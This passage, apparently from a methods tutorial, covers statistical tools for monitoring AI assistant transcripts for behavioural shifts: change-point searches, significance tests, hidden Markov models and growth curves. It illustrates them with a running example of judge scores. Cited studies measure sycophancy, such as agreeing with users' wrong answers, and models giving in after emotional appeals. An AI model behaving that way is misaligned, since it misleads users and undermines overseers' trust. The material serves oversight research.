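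PELT's expected running time grows only in proportion to $n$ under certain conditions, mainly that the number of changes grows in proportion to the length of the series. A transcript with one or two changes doesn't meet this condition, and in the worst case PELT is as slow as optimal partitioning. Speed doesn't matter for 20 turns, which have only 210 possible segments to evaluate, but it does for long agent sessions or scores on individual tokens.

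Killick and colleagues compared the searches on almost eight years of hourly wave heights in the North Atlantic. PELT found 17 changes between calm and stormy periods, while binary segmentation found six and missed every transition between 2008 and 2012. But in simulations where the number of changes stayed fixed as the series grew, the difference in accuracy was negligible. For a short transcript, PELT's exact search takes almost no computation and protects against missed excursions, so there is little reason to use anything else.

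### Slopes that look like steps

A method that fits constant levels approximates a gradual trend with a series of steps. If the score rises steadily by 0.1 per turn over 20 turns, splitting the conversation in half reduces the fitting error by 10.0, even without noise. This exceeds the penalty for adding a change point, so the method falsely reports a sudden change at turn 11.

Kopteva (2026), in *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, removed a linear trend before running PELT. Kopteva sampled posts from Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, about every six hours for two months. One series measured how similar the posts in each sample were to one another, and the other measured how far the average embedding had moved since the previous sample. Kopteva chose the penalty with a BIC-like score, then reran PELT with that penalty divided and multiplied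 by $\sqrt{3}$ to see which boundaries remained.

| Series | Changes at the lower penalty | At the chosen penalty | At the higher penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity within a sample | 22 | 12 | 5 |
| Movement between samples | 17 | 5 | 3 |

The counts mean little by themselves because they depend so heavily on the penalty. The surviving dates are more informative. All three in the second series fall within about two days of one in the first, but both series come from the same posts and could share the same sampling errors. Kopteva treats the boundaries only as candidates and would want to see another measurement change at the same time. Some are probably false, because neighboring values remained correlated after detrending. For within-sample similarity, the fitted decay time of 10.8 hours implies a correlation above 0.5 between neighboring samples.

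Detrending can also hide a real step. In the running example, a fitted straight line absorbs most of the change. A split at turn 13 then lowers the objective by only 3.3, less than the penalty of 6.0, so the exact search finds nothing. It is better to compare the step and the line directly. With BIC penalties included, the objective is 26.0 for the step model and 34.8 for the straight line, so the step is the better description. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) builds this comparison into the search by estimating trends, correlation and change points together.

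### Kernel methods for embeddings

Embeddings are vectors, and a change in them may not be a simple shift of the average. A *kernel* $k(x, y)$ is a measure of similarity between two observations that can replace squared deviations in the cost. For a segment $S$ with $|S|$ observations, the cost becomes

$$C(S) = \sum_{i \in S} k(y_i, y_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,\,j \in S} k(y_i, y_j).$$

The cost is low when the observations in a segment resemble one another. If $k(x,y)$ is the ordinary product $xy$, the cost reduces to the sum of squared deviations (Arlot, Celisse and Harchaoui, 2012, *A Kernel Multiple Change-point Algorithm via Model Selection*). The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2h^2)$, can respond to any change in the distribution because it is *characteristic*, meaning that it distinguishes any two different distributions.

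Suppose a model's scores are 2, 2, 2, 2 and then 0, 4, 0, 4. Both halves average 2, so splitting them does not reduce the squared-error loss. With the Gaussian kernel and $h = 1$, the split reduces the loss by about 2.5. This reduction is on a different scale from the one in the running example, so the penalty needs separate calibration.

Arlot and colleagues showed in experiments that kernel change-point detection finds changes even when the mean and variance stay constant. *Consistent change-point detection with kernels* (Garreau and Arlot, 2016) proves that the method recovers the right number of changes with high probability if the penalty is well chosen. Both analyses assume independent observations.

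Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Unsupervised Text Segmentation via Kernel Change-Point Detection on Sentence Embeddings*, relax the independence assumption to *m-dependence*, under which sentences more than $m$ positions apart are independent. They prove that the method locates every change to within a window of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$ if the changes are large enough and the segments are much longer than the window. For $T = 20$ this expression is 7.7, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful for a short conversation. The assumption of m-dependence also fits conversations poorly, because a model's fiftieth reply can return to something from its first. Jia and Diaz-Rodriguez call their theory a conservative check and rely on experiments for the practical case.

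In one experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote sentences on five topics, seeing only the previous 10, 20 or 30 sentences. The researchers then joined passages on different topics. Accuracy improved as the texts got longer. They also tested the method on existing text collections, with two kernels and four embedding models. They measured $P_k$, the probability that two sentences a fixed distance apart are wrongly placed in the same segment or in different ones, and WindowDiff, which compares the number of true and reported boundaries in a sliding window. Lower values are better for both. The table gives $P_k$.

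| Texts | Best of the eight kernel variants | Best other method without training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 300 articles | 32.4% | 38.1% |
| Wikipedia, 50 articles | 38.0% | 38.9% |
| Articles on chemical elements | 32.1% | 42.4% |
| Joined research abstracts | 7.9% | 27.1% |
| Synthetic texts, segments of 3 to 11 sentences | 5.0% | 4.0% |

Taking the best of eight variants makes the method look better than it is. On the 50 Wikipedia articles, the other seven variants were worse than the best competitor, and a method trained on labeled boundaries reached 16.5%. The kernel method works well on unrelated texts joined together, but much less well when one topic leads into the next, as it usually does in a conversation.

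The penalty was $c\sqrt{T \log T}$. Each kernel had one value of $c$ for all the collections, chosen without labels by looking for the bend in a curve. Cosine similarity isn't characteristic and falls outside the paper's theory, but it often beat the Gaussian kernel.

### Replies of unequal reliability

A judge can tell more from a long explanation than from "Yes, exactly", yet the cost so far counts both scores equally. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection*, had the same problem with sentences. They scored each sentence for how likely a language model was to have written it, and short sentences gave noisier scores. Their remedy is to weight each score by its inverse variance, $w_i = 1/\sigma_i^2$. For a split after position $t$ in a stretch from $s$ to $e$, they compute

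$$\sqrt{\frac{A\,B}{A+B}}\;\left|\bar y^{\,w}_{s:t} - \bar y^{\,w}_{t+1:e}\right|,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the total weights before and after the split and the bars are weighted averages. In theory, one very noisy score can spoil the error guarantee of the unweighted method but not that of the weighted one. The guarantee survives dependence between scores if it fades quickly enough, and rough estimates of the variances are sufficient.

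In documents with one switch between human and model authorship, the weighted and unweighted versions had almost the same WindowDiff error: 0.19 and 0.20 on encyclopedia-style answers, 0.10 for both on news, and 0.28 for both on stories. Weighting helped more when Li and colleagues used paragraphs of very different lengths. Both versions reported too many changes in news and stories. In stories, the weighted version reported an average of 2.6 changes beyond the one true change.

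### Is the change real?

An ordinary significance test at the best-fitting location exaggerates the evidence, because the search picked that location for having the largest apparent difference. This is known as "double dipping" (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *TUNE*). With 20 independent Gaussian scores and no change, the best of the 19 possible splits looks significant at the 5% level roughly one time in three. The BIC penalty of 6.0 is stricter but still produces a false detection in about one in seven conversations with no change. Lowering that rate to 5% requires a penalty of about 8.

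The simplest correction compares the largest saving with the largest savings found in data without changes. Jia and colleagues do this with the difference between the $h$ scores before a location and the $h$ scores after it, and set one threshold from the maximum difference over all locations in simulated data without changes. The threshold is valid whichever algorithm proposed the change point. With $h = 4$, the statistic at turn 13 is 4.0, which exceeds even the cautious threshold of 2.9 obtained by dividing the 5% significance level among all 13 possible locations.

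A permutation test avoids the Gaussian assumption. The analyst shuffles the scores many times, finds the best split each time, and counts how often it improves the fit as much as the best split in the real order. In the running example, fewer than one in 1,000 possible orders does. But shuffling destroys any correlation between neighboring turns, so a correlated series can appear to contain a change when it doesn't. *Change-point detection for multivariate and non-Euclidean data with local dependency* (2019) reports too many rejections for this reason. *DOMIC* (2026), which tests for changes in the dependence between variables, reports that ordinary permutation at the 5% level falsely detected a change in 24.5% of correlated series without one.

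Climate data show how ignoring correlation between neighboring values can make a change look significant. Grantham and colleagues describe an analysis of the apparent acceleration in global warming since about 2015. Once the analysis allowed for a correlation of about 0.53, the acceleration was no longer significant, and it would have had to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

Block permutation shuffles stretches of consecutive turns and keeps the order within each. Kirch (2007), in *Block Permutation Principles for the Change Analysis of Dependent Data*, proved that this gives the right critical values in long series for a broad class of correlated errors. In *DOMIC*, block permutation lowered the rejection rate to between 3.5% and 5%. But blocks that are too short don't lower the rate enough. *Change-Point Detection under Dependence Based on Two-Sample U-Statistics* (2013) found that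 tests with a fixed block length still rejected too often at a correlation of 0.8.

Long blocks weaken the test in a short conversation because they can be arranged in only a few ways. Splitting the running example into blocks of four turns gives five blocks, which have 120 possible orders. In 24 of these, the two high blocks end up together at the start or the end, so the p-value is 0.2 even though the change is plainly visible. Blocks of two turns give a p-value of about 0.01 but preserve only the correlation within each pair. With enough normal conversations, it's better to record the largest saving in each complete conversation and set the threshold from those values, as for online alarms.

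*Selective inference* tests whether the difference at an estimated change point is surprisingly large, given that the algorithm chose that location. Jewell, Fearnhead and Witten (2019) develop such tests in *Testing for a Change in Mean After Changepoint Detection* for binary segmentation and for the penalized cost that PELT minimizes. They vary the size of the difference at the estimated change point while holding the rest of the data fixed, and find the sizes at which the algorithm would still have chosen that location. They then calculate the p-value by comparing the observed difference only with those sizes.

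Suppose a change has a saving of 6.5 and the algorithm would have reported it for any saving above 6.0. The ordinary p-value is 0.01079, but the chance of exceeding 6.0 is 0.01431, so the selective p-value is $0.01079/0.01431 = 0.75$. The saving barely exceeds the threshold, and the test provides no further evidence for the change. The change in the running example, with a saving of 38.4, would remain highly significant.

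Earlier selective tests also held fixed details such as the order in which the algorithm found the changes, which made real changes harder to confirm. In an illustration by Jewell and colleagues, no longer holding these details fixed confirmed five more true changes without adding false ones. Most selective tests still assume independent Gaussian scores with a known variance, so correlated judge ratings can make their p-values too small.

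### How certain is the location?

Even when a change is real, its estimated location may be off by a few turns. In the running example, the scores are 24 times as probable if the change happened at turn 13 as if it happened at turn 15, the next best choice. If all locations were equally likely beforehand, turn 13 would have a probability of roughly 90%.

A smaller change is much harder to place. If every score from turn 13 on were one point lower, a change at turn 15 would save 10.1 and one at turn 13 only 9.6. The method would still clearly detect a change but place it two turns late. Longer conversations don't help, because only the scores near the change show where it happened. Jia and colleagues note that even the best methods can miss by several time points, however long the series. They and Jewell and colleagues therefore test whether the mean changed *near* the estimate, which is usually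 the more useful question. An analyst looking for the cause should read several turns on either side of the estimate.

### Topic shifts and behavior shifts

A boundary in a series of embeddings often marks only a change of topic, as when the café owner moves on to staff schedules. The tests on Wikipedia and abstracts were meant to find topic changes, but in a study of behavior these are false positives.

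Topic methods can also miss a change in behavior when the topic stays the same. Li and colleagues tested TextTiling, which looks for drops in similarity between neighboring passages. It found no boundary in any of their documents with a single change of author, while the methods based on authorship scores usually found at least one.

To tell a change in behavior from a change of topic, an analyst can segment the user's messages as well as the model's replies. A boundary that appears only in the replies is more likely to reflect a change in behavior, while one that appears in both needs a closer look because the model may have steered the user to the new topic. Embedding the answers to a fixed probe question avoids most of this problem. Scoring the behavior itself at each turn is better still, and embedding boundaries can then help explain why the score changed.

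## Hidden Markov models of behavioral regimes

Segmentation gives each stretch of a transcript its own level. If the café model questions the sales forecast, accepts it from turn 6 to turn 15, and then questions it again, a segmentation method reports three stretches and does not connect the third to the first. A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) has a small set of states that a conversation can leave and re-enter. *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2011) uses an HMM to divide recordings of meetings by speaker because each person speaks in many separate stretches.

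All conversations share the same states. An analyst can learn from 500 transcripts what scores look like when a model agrees with everything, then recognize a three-turn visit to that state in a new transcript. Bayesian online detection, by contrast, has to estimate the level of each new regime from scratch. The drawback of fixed states is that a hidden Markov model assigns even new kinds of behavior to an existing state. If the states are at 2 and 4, it assigns a sudden fall to 0 to the state at 2 with near certainty, because 0 is closer to 2 than to 4. The analyst should therefore check whether the scores are plausible under any of the states.

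### The model

At each turn $t$ the conversation is in a state $S_t$ that nobody observes, numbered from 1 to $K$. A transition matrix gives the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$, and each state has its own distribution of scores, $f_k$:

$$\gamma_{ij} = P(S_t = j \mid S_{t-1} = i), \qquad y_t \mid S_t = k \;\sim\; f_k.$$

The basic hidden Markov model assumes that the next state depends only on the present one and that each score depends only on the state at that turn (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017, *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*).

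In the running example, state 1 has mean 2 and state 2 has mean 4, both with variance 0.5. At each turn, the conversation stays in its current state with probability 0.95 and switches with probability 0.05.

### Inferring the state

*Filtering* gives the probability of each state from the scores so far. The forward algorithm updates it as Shiryaev's rule does, first for a possible switch and then for the new score, but it also allows a return to state 1. If $q_t$ is the probability of state 2 after turn $t$, then

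$$\tilde q_t = 0.95\,q_{t-1} + 0.05\,(1-q_{t-1}), \qquad q_t = \frac{\tilde q_t\, e^{4(y_t-3)}}{\tilde q_t\, e^{4(y_t-3)} + 1 - \tilde q_t}.$$

After the first few scores, the probability never exceeds 0.05 until turn 13, when a score of 4 raises it to 0.75. The 3 at turn 14 is equally likely in both states, so only the first step changes the probability. The possibility of a return lowers it to 0.72, compared with 0.76 under Shiryaev's rule. The 5 at turn 15 raises it above 0.99.

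*Smoothing* uses the later scores too. The forward–backward algorithm adds a second pass, from the last turn to the first, which computes the probability of the later scores given each state at turn $t$. Multiplying the results of the two passes and rescaling gives the smoothed probability of each state.

| Turn | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| State 2, filtered | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.72 | above 0.99 |
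| State 2, smoothed | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The *Viterbi algorithm* finds the single most probable path through the states. At each turn it keeps only the best path into each state, so it doesn't have to list every possible path. In the example, switching states rather than staying lowers a path's log probability by $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ nats, and the best path switches once, at turn 13. Assigning an isolated 4 among the early turns to state 2 would gain 4 nats but lose 5.9 from the two switches required, so the best path would stay in state 1. An isolated 5 would gain 8 nats, so the best path would visit state 2 for one turn. An HMM can therefore still label a single odd reply as a regime.

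Only filtering suits an online alarm, because smoothing and Viterbi revise earlier labels as new scores arrive. After turn 13, the best path ends in state 2, but a score of 2 at turn 14 would have moved turn 13 back to state 1. Comparing smoothed labels with the true change points will make a detector look faster than it could be in use. With an alarm threshold of 0.9 on the filtered probability, the example gives an alarm at turn 15, like the other online detectors. This threshold needs the same calibration as any other.

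### Fitting the model

The analyst rarely knows the means and transition probabilities in advance. *Expectation-maximization* (EM) estimates them by alternating between two steps. With the current parameters, the forward–backward algorithm computes the probability of each state at each turn and of each pair of states at neighboring turns. The new mean of state $k$ is then a weighted average of all the scores,

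$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{\sum_t P(S_t = k \mid y_1,\dots,y_T)\, y_t}{\sum_t P(S_t = k \mid y_1,\dots,y_T)},$$

and the new transition probability from $i$ to $j$ is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of turns in $i$ that have a successor. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the procedure can stop at a local maximum. Pohle and colleagues, who maximized the likelihood numerically, started each fit in their simulations from 150 random points to reduce that risk.

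One conversation contains too few switches to estimate the transition probabilities reliably. In the running example, the first regime has twelve turns and one exit, so the estimated probability of staying is about 11/12, or 0.92. The second regime has eight turns and no exit, so its estimate goes to 1 and the fitted HMM would assign zero probability to a return to normal. Pooling transcripts solves this, and an online alarm has to use parameters from earlier conversations anyway.

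### How long a regime lasts

If a state has probability $a$ of continuing at each turn, the length $D$ of a stay follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(D = k) = a^{k-1}(1-a), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

With a self-transition probability of $a = 0.95$, stays in a regime last 20 turns on average. But the most likely length is one turn, 23% of stays end within five turns, and 5% last longer than 60. The chance of leaving is the same after one turn as after fifty, which poorly describes a persona that usually holds for about ten turns and then fades, or a model that gives in only after prolonged pressure.

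The value 0.95 also implies that 62% of normal 20-turn conversations will contain a switch. If only one in 1,000 does, the probability of staying in state 1 is about 0.99995. With 0.95 still used for state 2, the filtered probability in the running example is only 0.89 at turn 15 and passes 0.99 at turn 16. A realistic transition matrix therefore delays the alarm by a turn.

A *hidden semi-Markov model* removes the restriction on lengths by drawing the length of each stay from the state's own distribution, which can peak at ten turns. Johnson and Willsky (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, report that this takes about $T^2K + TK^2$ operations, compared with $TK^2$ for an ordinary HMM. The difference doesn't matter in practice for 20 turns. They also account for the end of the conversation cutting off the last stay. In the running example, the second regime lasts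 *at least* eight turns, and recording it as exactly eight would make such regimes look shorter than they are. Short conversations contain few complete stays, so estimating the shape of the distribution takes many conversations.

*Sticky* HMMs make long stays more likely but keep their geometric distribution. Fox and colleagues developed theirs for a *nonparametric* HMM, which allows an unlimited number of states and lets the data determine how many are in use. Without an extra push toward staying, their model created redundant states and jumped rapidly among them. The sticky version adds a weight $\kappa$ to staying put, so that the expected probability of remaining in state $k$ is

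$$\frac{\alpha\beta_k + \kappa}{\alpha + \kappa}.$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the overall popularity of state $k$, and $\alpha$ controls how closely each state's transitions follow those popularities. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_k = 0.5$, raising $\kappa$ from 0 to 9 raises the expected probability of staying in state $k$ from 0.5 to 0.95. Fox and colleagues saw no need for a semi-Markov model because the lengths of speakers' turns in their recordings fitted a geometric distribution reasonably well. Plotting the lengths of regimes in conversations against a geometric distribution would help show whether a semi-Markov model is needed there.

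*Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (Ragu and Jonelagadda, 2026) compares an ordinary Gaussian HMM with a sticky one on 57 mock consultations between doctors and patients. Software rated each utterance for how positive and how agitated it was, and both HMMs divided the ratings into emotional regimes. GPT-5.4 produced reference labels from the transcripts.

| Average over 57 consultations | Gaussian HMM | Sticky HMM |
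|---|---|---|
| Length of a regime, in utterances | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Regimes of a single utterance | 56% | 6% |
| Switches per consultation | 21.1 | 5.3 |
| Agreement with GPT-5.4's labels (0 to 1) | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Match with GPT-5.4's boundaries (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The first three rows mostly reflect the design, since a sticky prior produces longer regimes whether or not the data contain them. The agreement in the fourth row is better evidence, and the sticky model did better on 48 of the 57 consultations. But GPT-5.4 was instructed to identify sustained states and ignore minor variations, which also favors long regimes. The last row matters most for change detection, and the improvement there was small, even though boundaries off by one utterance counted as correct.

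The study only partly applies to flagging changes in an assistant, because it tracks the emotions of human patients, has no human labels, and reports Viterbi paths, which don't show how soon a live monitor would detect a switch. Its most useful finding for assistant transcripts is probably that the ordinary HMM switched too often, about 21 times per consultation, when GPT-5.4 found fewer than four distinct regimes.

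### How many states

The usual way to choose $K$ is to fit a model for each of several values and take the one with the lowest BIC. Pohle and colleagues tested this on simulated data with two true states. For each of several departures from the basic HMM, they generated 100 data sets of 5,000 observations, then fitted the basic HMM with two to five states.

| Departure from the basic HMM | BIC chose 2 states | BIC chose 3 |
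|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Individuals differ in level | 79% | 15% |
| Outliers in 0.5% of observations | 30% | 70% |
| Switching rates vary over the day | 14% | 84% |
| Observations correlated within a state | 5% | 95% |
| Stays not geometric | 0% | 100% |

The extra state fits features of the data that the model leaves out. Conversations probably have most of these features, and 250 transcripts of 20 turns each also give 5,000 observations. The integrated completed likelihood, a criterion that favors clearly separated states, selected two states in every run of the last three rows. But it can merge real states whose scores overlap, such as polite hedging and mild agreement.

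Pohle and colleagues treat information criteria such as BIC only as guidance for choosing the number of states, $K$. They suggest fixing a plausible range of $K$ beforehand, examining what each fitted state contains, checking the residuals, and reporting several models if none is clearly best. They applied this approach to 25,103 hourly positions of a muskox. The five-state model had the best BIC and was the largest they tried, although biologists would expect three or four states. For transcripts, examining a state means reading a sample of the replies assigned to it. If two readers can't tell the replies in state 2 from those in state 3, the distinction is of little use for monitoring.

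### Transitions that depend on the user

A user's message can change the chance that the model switches, and not only the score within a state. *(Re)building Cooperation* uses an HMM of this kind for people in an investment game, where the size of the investment a player receives affects how likely the player is to change strategy. For a conversation with two states, the equivalent is

$$P(S_t = 2 \mid S_{t-1} = 1, u_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 u_t)}},$$

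where $u_t$ is again 1 after an emotional appeal and 0 otherwise. With $\beta_0 = -2.94$ and $\beta_1 = 1.56$, the chance of a switch is 5% after an ordinary message and 20% after an appeal. If an appeal had come just before turn 13 in the running example, the filtered probability at that turn would be 0.93 instead of 0.75. Unlike a baseline that predicts higher scores after an appeal, this version makes the alarm more sensitive at the moments when the model is most likely to give in.

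### Does one occurrence make the next likelier?

The model's own last reply may matter as much as the user's message. *Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) estimated transition probabilities for refusal, sycophancy and hallucination, using 100 conversations of 20 turns for each combination of three open models and six question sets. A program labeled each reply by matching phrases, so the states were observed and the statistical model was an ordinary Markov chain rather than a hidden one.

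The measure is the sum of two probabilities, that the behavior persists and that its absence persists. If history has no influence, the sum is 1. It averaged 1.31 and was highest, at 1.57 and 1.59, on the two sets of questions about refusal.

| Behavior | Chance after a reply that showed it | Chance after one that didn't | Implied average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a request (SORRY-Bench) | 90% | 33% | 10 turns |
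| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 1.3 turns |
| Giving a wrong answer to a trivia question | 44% | 32% | 1.8 turns |

One sycophantic reply more than doubled the chance of another, but the typical run ended almost immediately. An HMM with a 0.95 probability of staying in the same state would describe that behavior poorly.

These probabilities also overstate the influence of history, because Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other. A model that refuses one question about weapons will tend to refuse the next, even if its earlier reply has no influence. Grouping similar questions can produce a large sum even without carryover. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests in half the conversations and 10% in the other half, with every reply independent. The pooled data then give a sum of 1.64. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average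 sum fell to 1.06. They interpret this drop as a sign that carryover needs a coherent topic, but it would also be expected if the questions had produced most of the persistence.

A further test with Llama 3.1 8B separates the two explanations better by comparing answers to the same question after replies that did and didn't show the behavior. The sums were 1.17 and 1.05 for refusal, 1.20 and 1.13 for sycophancy, and 1.03 on both sets of questions about hallucination. Some carryover therefore remains for sycophancy, but for refusal it is far below the headline figures. Only the original test is available for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, where the sums ranged from 0.99 to 1.40.

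The study comes closer to assistant behavior than the work on consultations, but it measures persistence, not when behavior changes. Its conversations are lists of separate questions, and no users push back. The phrase matching mislabeled 6.5% of a sample of 900 replies. An HMM could treat the labels as noisy scores, so a single mislabeled reply wouldn't count as two switches.

### Switching dynamics

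The basic HMM has no memory within a state, so it can mistake correlated scores for a new regime, as a simple CUSUM does. If 60% of any deviation carries over and a chance score of 4 is followed by the expected 3.2 and 2.7, the filtered probability of state 2 in the running example goes to 0.75, 0.85 and 0.59, although nothing has changed. An autoregressive HMM adds the previous score to each state's distribution:

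$$y_t = c_k + \phi_k\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{when } S_t = k.$$

The states can now differ in how scores change from turn to turn, as well as in their average level. The smaller $\phi_k$ is, the faster scores return to that level after a deviation, such as a bad reply.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, studied the reasoning that models write out before an answer. They recorded internal activations at the end of each sentence, compressed them to a few dimensions, fitted switching linear dynamics by EM and chose $K$ by BIC. They did this for four pairs of models, each with a base model and a version trained for reasoning.

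Despite the title, persistence rose noticeably in only two of the four pairs and hardly changed in the others. The probability of staying in a state rose from 0.70 to 0.82 for the Llama pair, which lengthens the average stay from 3.3 sentences to 5.6, and from 0.74 to 0.79 for the largest pair. Transitions in the reasoning versions were further from random switching, and this result was more consistent across pairs.

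The study's checks are worth copying. If the states form a Markov chain, the square of the transition matrix should predict the state two steps later. In the running example, the sequence should be in the same state two steps later 90.5% of the time. The reasoning models came closer to this prediction than shuffled sequences did. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the sentences themselves, stays in each state became much shorter and the switching model predicted worse than a single linear rule. But shuffling destroys smooth movement as well as abrupt switching, so this control shows that order matters but not that discrete states exist.

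Some evidence suggests that the states carry useful information. A method that dropped unpromising partial solutions, based partly on their states, beat majority voting in 11 of 12 settings, and by an average of 4.5 percentage points across all 12. However, the units were sentences within a single answer, mostly to math problems, and the method needs access to activations. Harrasse and colleagues didn't study conversations and make no claim about long-horizon or agentic tasks.

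### When a smooth trend looks like states

Like segmentation into constant levels, an HMM turns a gradual change into jumps. Suppose the average score starts at 2 and rises by 0.1 per turn. Without noise, the filtered probability of state 2 in the running example is 0.10 after ten turns and 0.91 after fourteen. A plot of this probability would suggest an abrupt switch, though the score rises by only 0.4 points over those four turns.

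*A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems* (Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé, 2025) demonstrated the problem on simulated particles that moved continuously. In one simulation the particle stayed in a single valley, so there was only one true state. A two-state HMM nevertheless produced a clean sequence of switches between two states. BIC chose three states, and a nonparametric HMM also found several. The three-state fit and the BIC fit were almost identical, so agreement between methods does not show that the states are real.

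When Schweiger and colleagues used data with two true valleys and no measurement noise, BIC selected five states, the most they tried. Adding noise or averaging the data over time reduced the number to two. They warn against using this as a remedy, because an analyst who doesn't know the true number could average until any desired number appeared. The same warning applies to moving averages of judge scores.

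Sgouralis and Pressé (2016), in *ICON*, estimate the drift and the states together. They model each measurement as the sum of a state's output and a smooth drift curve. The curve must average zero, because otherwise a constant could be shifted from one to the other without changing the sum. Removing the drift first is riskier because any error in estimating it carries over into the states. *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning* models animals learning a task, using a new state to capture a sudden change and letting the behavior within each state shift slowly between sessions. Both approaches need enough data to separate sudden changes from slow ones, and a 20-turn conversation with a single abrupt change probably has too little.

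Simulated drift shows whether a particular data set can support the claim that states exist:

1. Fit a smooth trend without states to the real conversations, including the noise and the correlation between turns.
2. Simulate many sets of conversations from it, with the same lengths and the same whole-number scale.
3. Run the complete HMM analysis on each set, including the choice of $K$.
4. Compare the number of states, the lengths of stays and the improvement in fit with those from the real data.

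If drift alone produces two clear states in half the simulated datasets, finding two in the real data is weak evidence of distinct regimes. The analyst should also simulate from the fitted HMM and check that the procedure recovers that model's states. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* tests its method both on simulated brain activity that ramps up gradually and on simulated activity that jumps.

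Sometimes the data don't show whether a change is gradual or abrupt. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* classified individual recordings of dopamine signals and found that about half fitted a ramp best and half a step. Averaging the series first doesn't help, because it can make abrupt changes look gradual. If every conversation jumps from 2 to 4 at a single turn, and those turns are spread evenly over 20, the average score rises smoothly by 0.1 per turn.

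## Growth curves and time-to-failure models

A growth curve is a regression of scores on turn number, fitted to many conversations at once. It estimates the usual trend and how far individual conversations depart from it. If $y_{it}$ is the score of conversation $i$ at turn $t$, the simplest version is

$$y_{it} = (\beta_0 + b_{0i}) + (\beta_1 + b_{1i})\,t + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

The average conversation starts at level $\beta_0$ and changes by $\beta_1$ per turn. Conversation $i$ differs from that level by $b_{0i}$ and from that slope by $b_{1i}$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the noise in a single score. The model treats $b_{0i}$ and $b_{1i}$ as random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates how widely they vary. It can distinguish a conversation whose scores are high throughout from one whose scores are rising, which a plain average over conversations cannot do.

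### Judging one conversation against the rest

A slope estimated from a few turns is mostly noise, so the model pulls it toward the average slope. This is called *partial pooling*. If the slopes of normal conversations have variance $\omega^2$, and the slope fitted to conversation $i$ alone, $\hat s_i$, has sampling variance $v_i$, the predicted departure is approximately

$$\hat b_{1i} = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + v_i}\,(\hat s_i - \beta_1), \qquad v_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_t (t - \bar t\,)^2}.$$

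Suppose normal slopes average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.5, as in the running example. After five turns the fitted slope gets a weight of 5%, so an alarming slope of 0.3 per turn shrinks to 0.014. After 20 turns the weight is 77%.

A straight line fitted to the running example rises by 0.14 per turn, and partial pooling reduces that to 0.11. Fitted slopes of normal 20-turn conversations would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\omega^2 + v_i} = 0.057$, so the example's fitted slope of 0.14 is 2.5 standard deviations above average. If an analyst refitted the line after every turn, the slope would first be more than two standard deviations above average at turn 16, three turns after the change.

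The alternative is to predict each new score from the earlier ones and flag a large prediction error, or residual. If normal levels average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, the prediction for turn 13 is 1.96, with a standard deviation of 0.78. The actual score of 4 is 2.6 standard deviations above the prediction. Residuals respond faster than slopes to a jump, but slopes are better evidence of drift. Since a single large residual may just reflect an odd reply, it makes sense to feed the residuals into a CUSUM.

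The prediction must use only earlier turns. If the line is fitted to all 20 turns, the change alters its slope, and the largest residual falls at turn 11, two turns before the change.

### Adding a knot

A conversation may be stable for a while and then start to drift. A growth curve can represent this with a *knot*, a turn $\tau_i$ at which the slope changes:

$$y_{it} = (\beta_0 + b_{0i}) + (\beta_1 + b_{1i})\,t + (\beta_2 + b_{2i})\,\max(0,\, t - \tau_i) + \varepsilon_{it}.$$

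The average slope is $\beta_1$ before the knot and $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ after it. The analyst can fix the knot in advance, estimate one for all conversations, or let each conversation have its own. The software package *nlive* (2023), written for studies of mental decline in old age, estimates a separate level, two slopes and a knot for each person.

A knot changes the line's slope but keeps the line continuous, so it describes a jump poorly. The table compares four descriptions of the running example by BIC, computed here as $n \ln(\text{SSE}/n) + p \ln n$, where SSE is the squared error, $n = 20$ and $p$ is the number of parameters for the mean.

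| Description | Parameters | Squared error | BIC above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level | 1 | 29.2 | 15.4 |
| Straight line | 2 | 15.9 | 6.3 |
| Line with a knot at turn 11 (the best place) | 4 | 14.2 | 10.0 |
| Step at turn 13 | 3 | 10.0 | 0 |

The step has one more parameter than the straight line, which adds a penalty of $\ln 20 = 3.0$ points, but its score is still better by about 6 points. That gives odds of roughly 23 to 1 in favor of the step if both models were equally plausible beforehand. The gap was 8.8 in the section on segmentation because the noise variance was known there. Here each model estimates its own variance, and the line's estimate can absorb part of its misfit.

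### A smooth average can hide sudden changes

If every conversation jumps at a different turn, the average rises smoothly. Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026), in *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, work out the same effect for slopes. They let each individual's slope move from $\beta_1$ to $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ along a curve,

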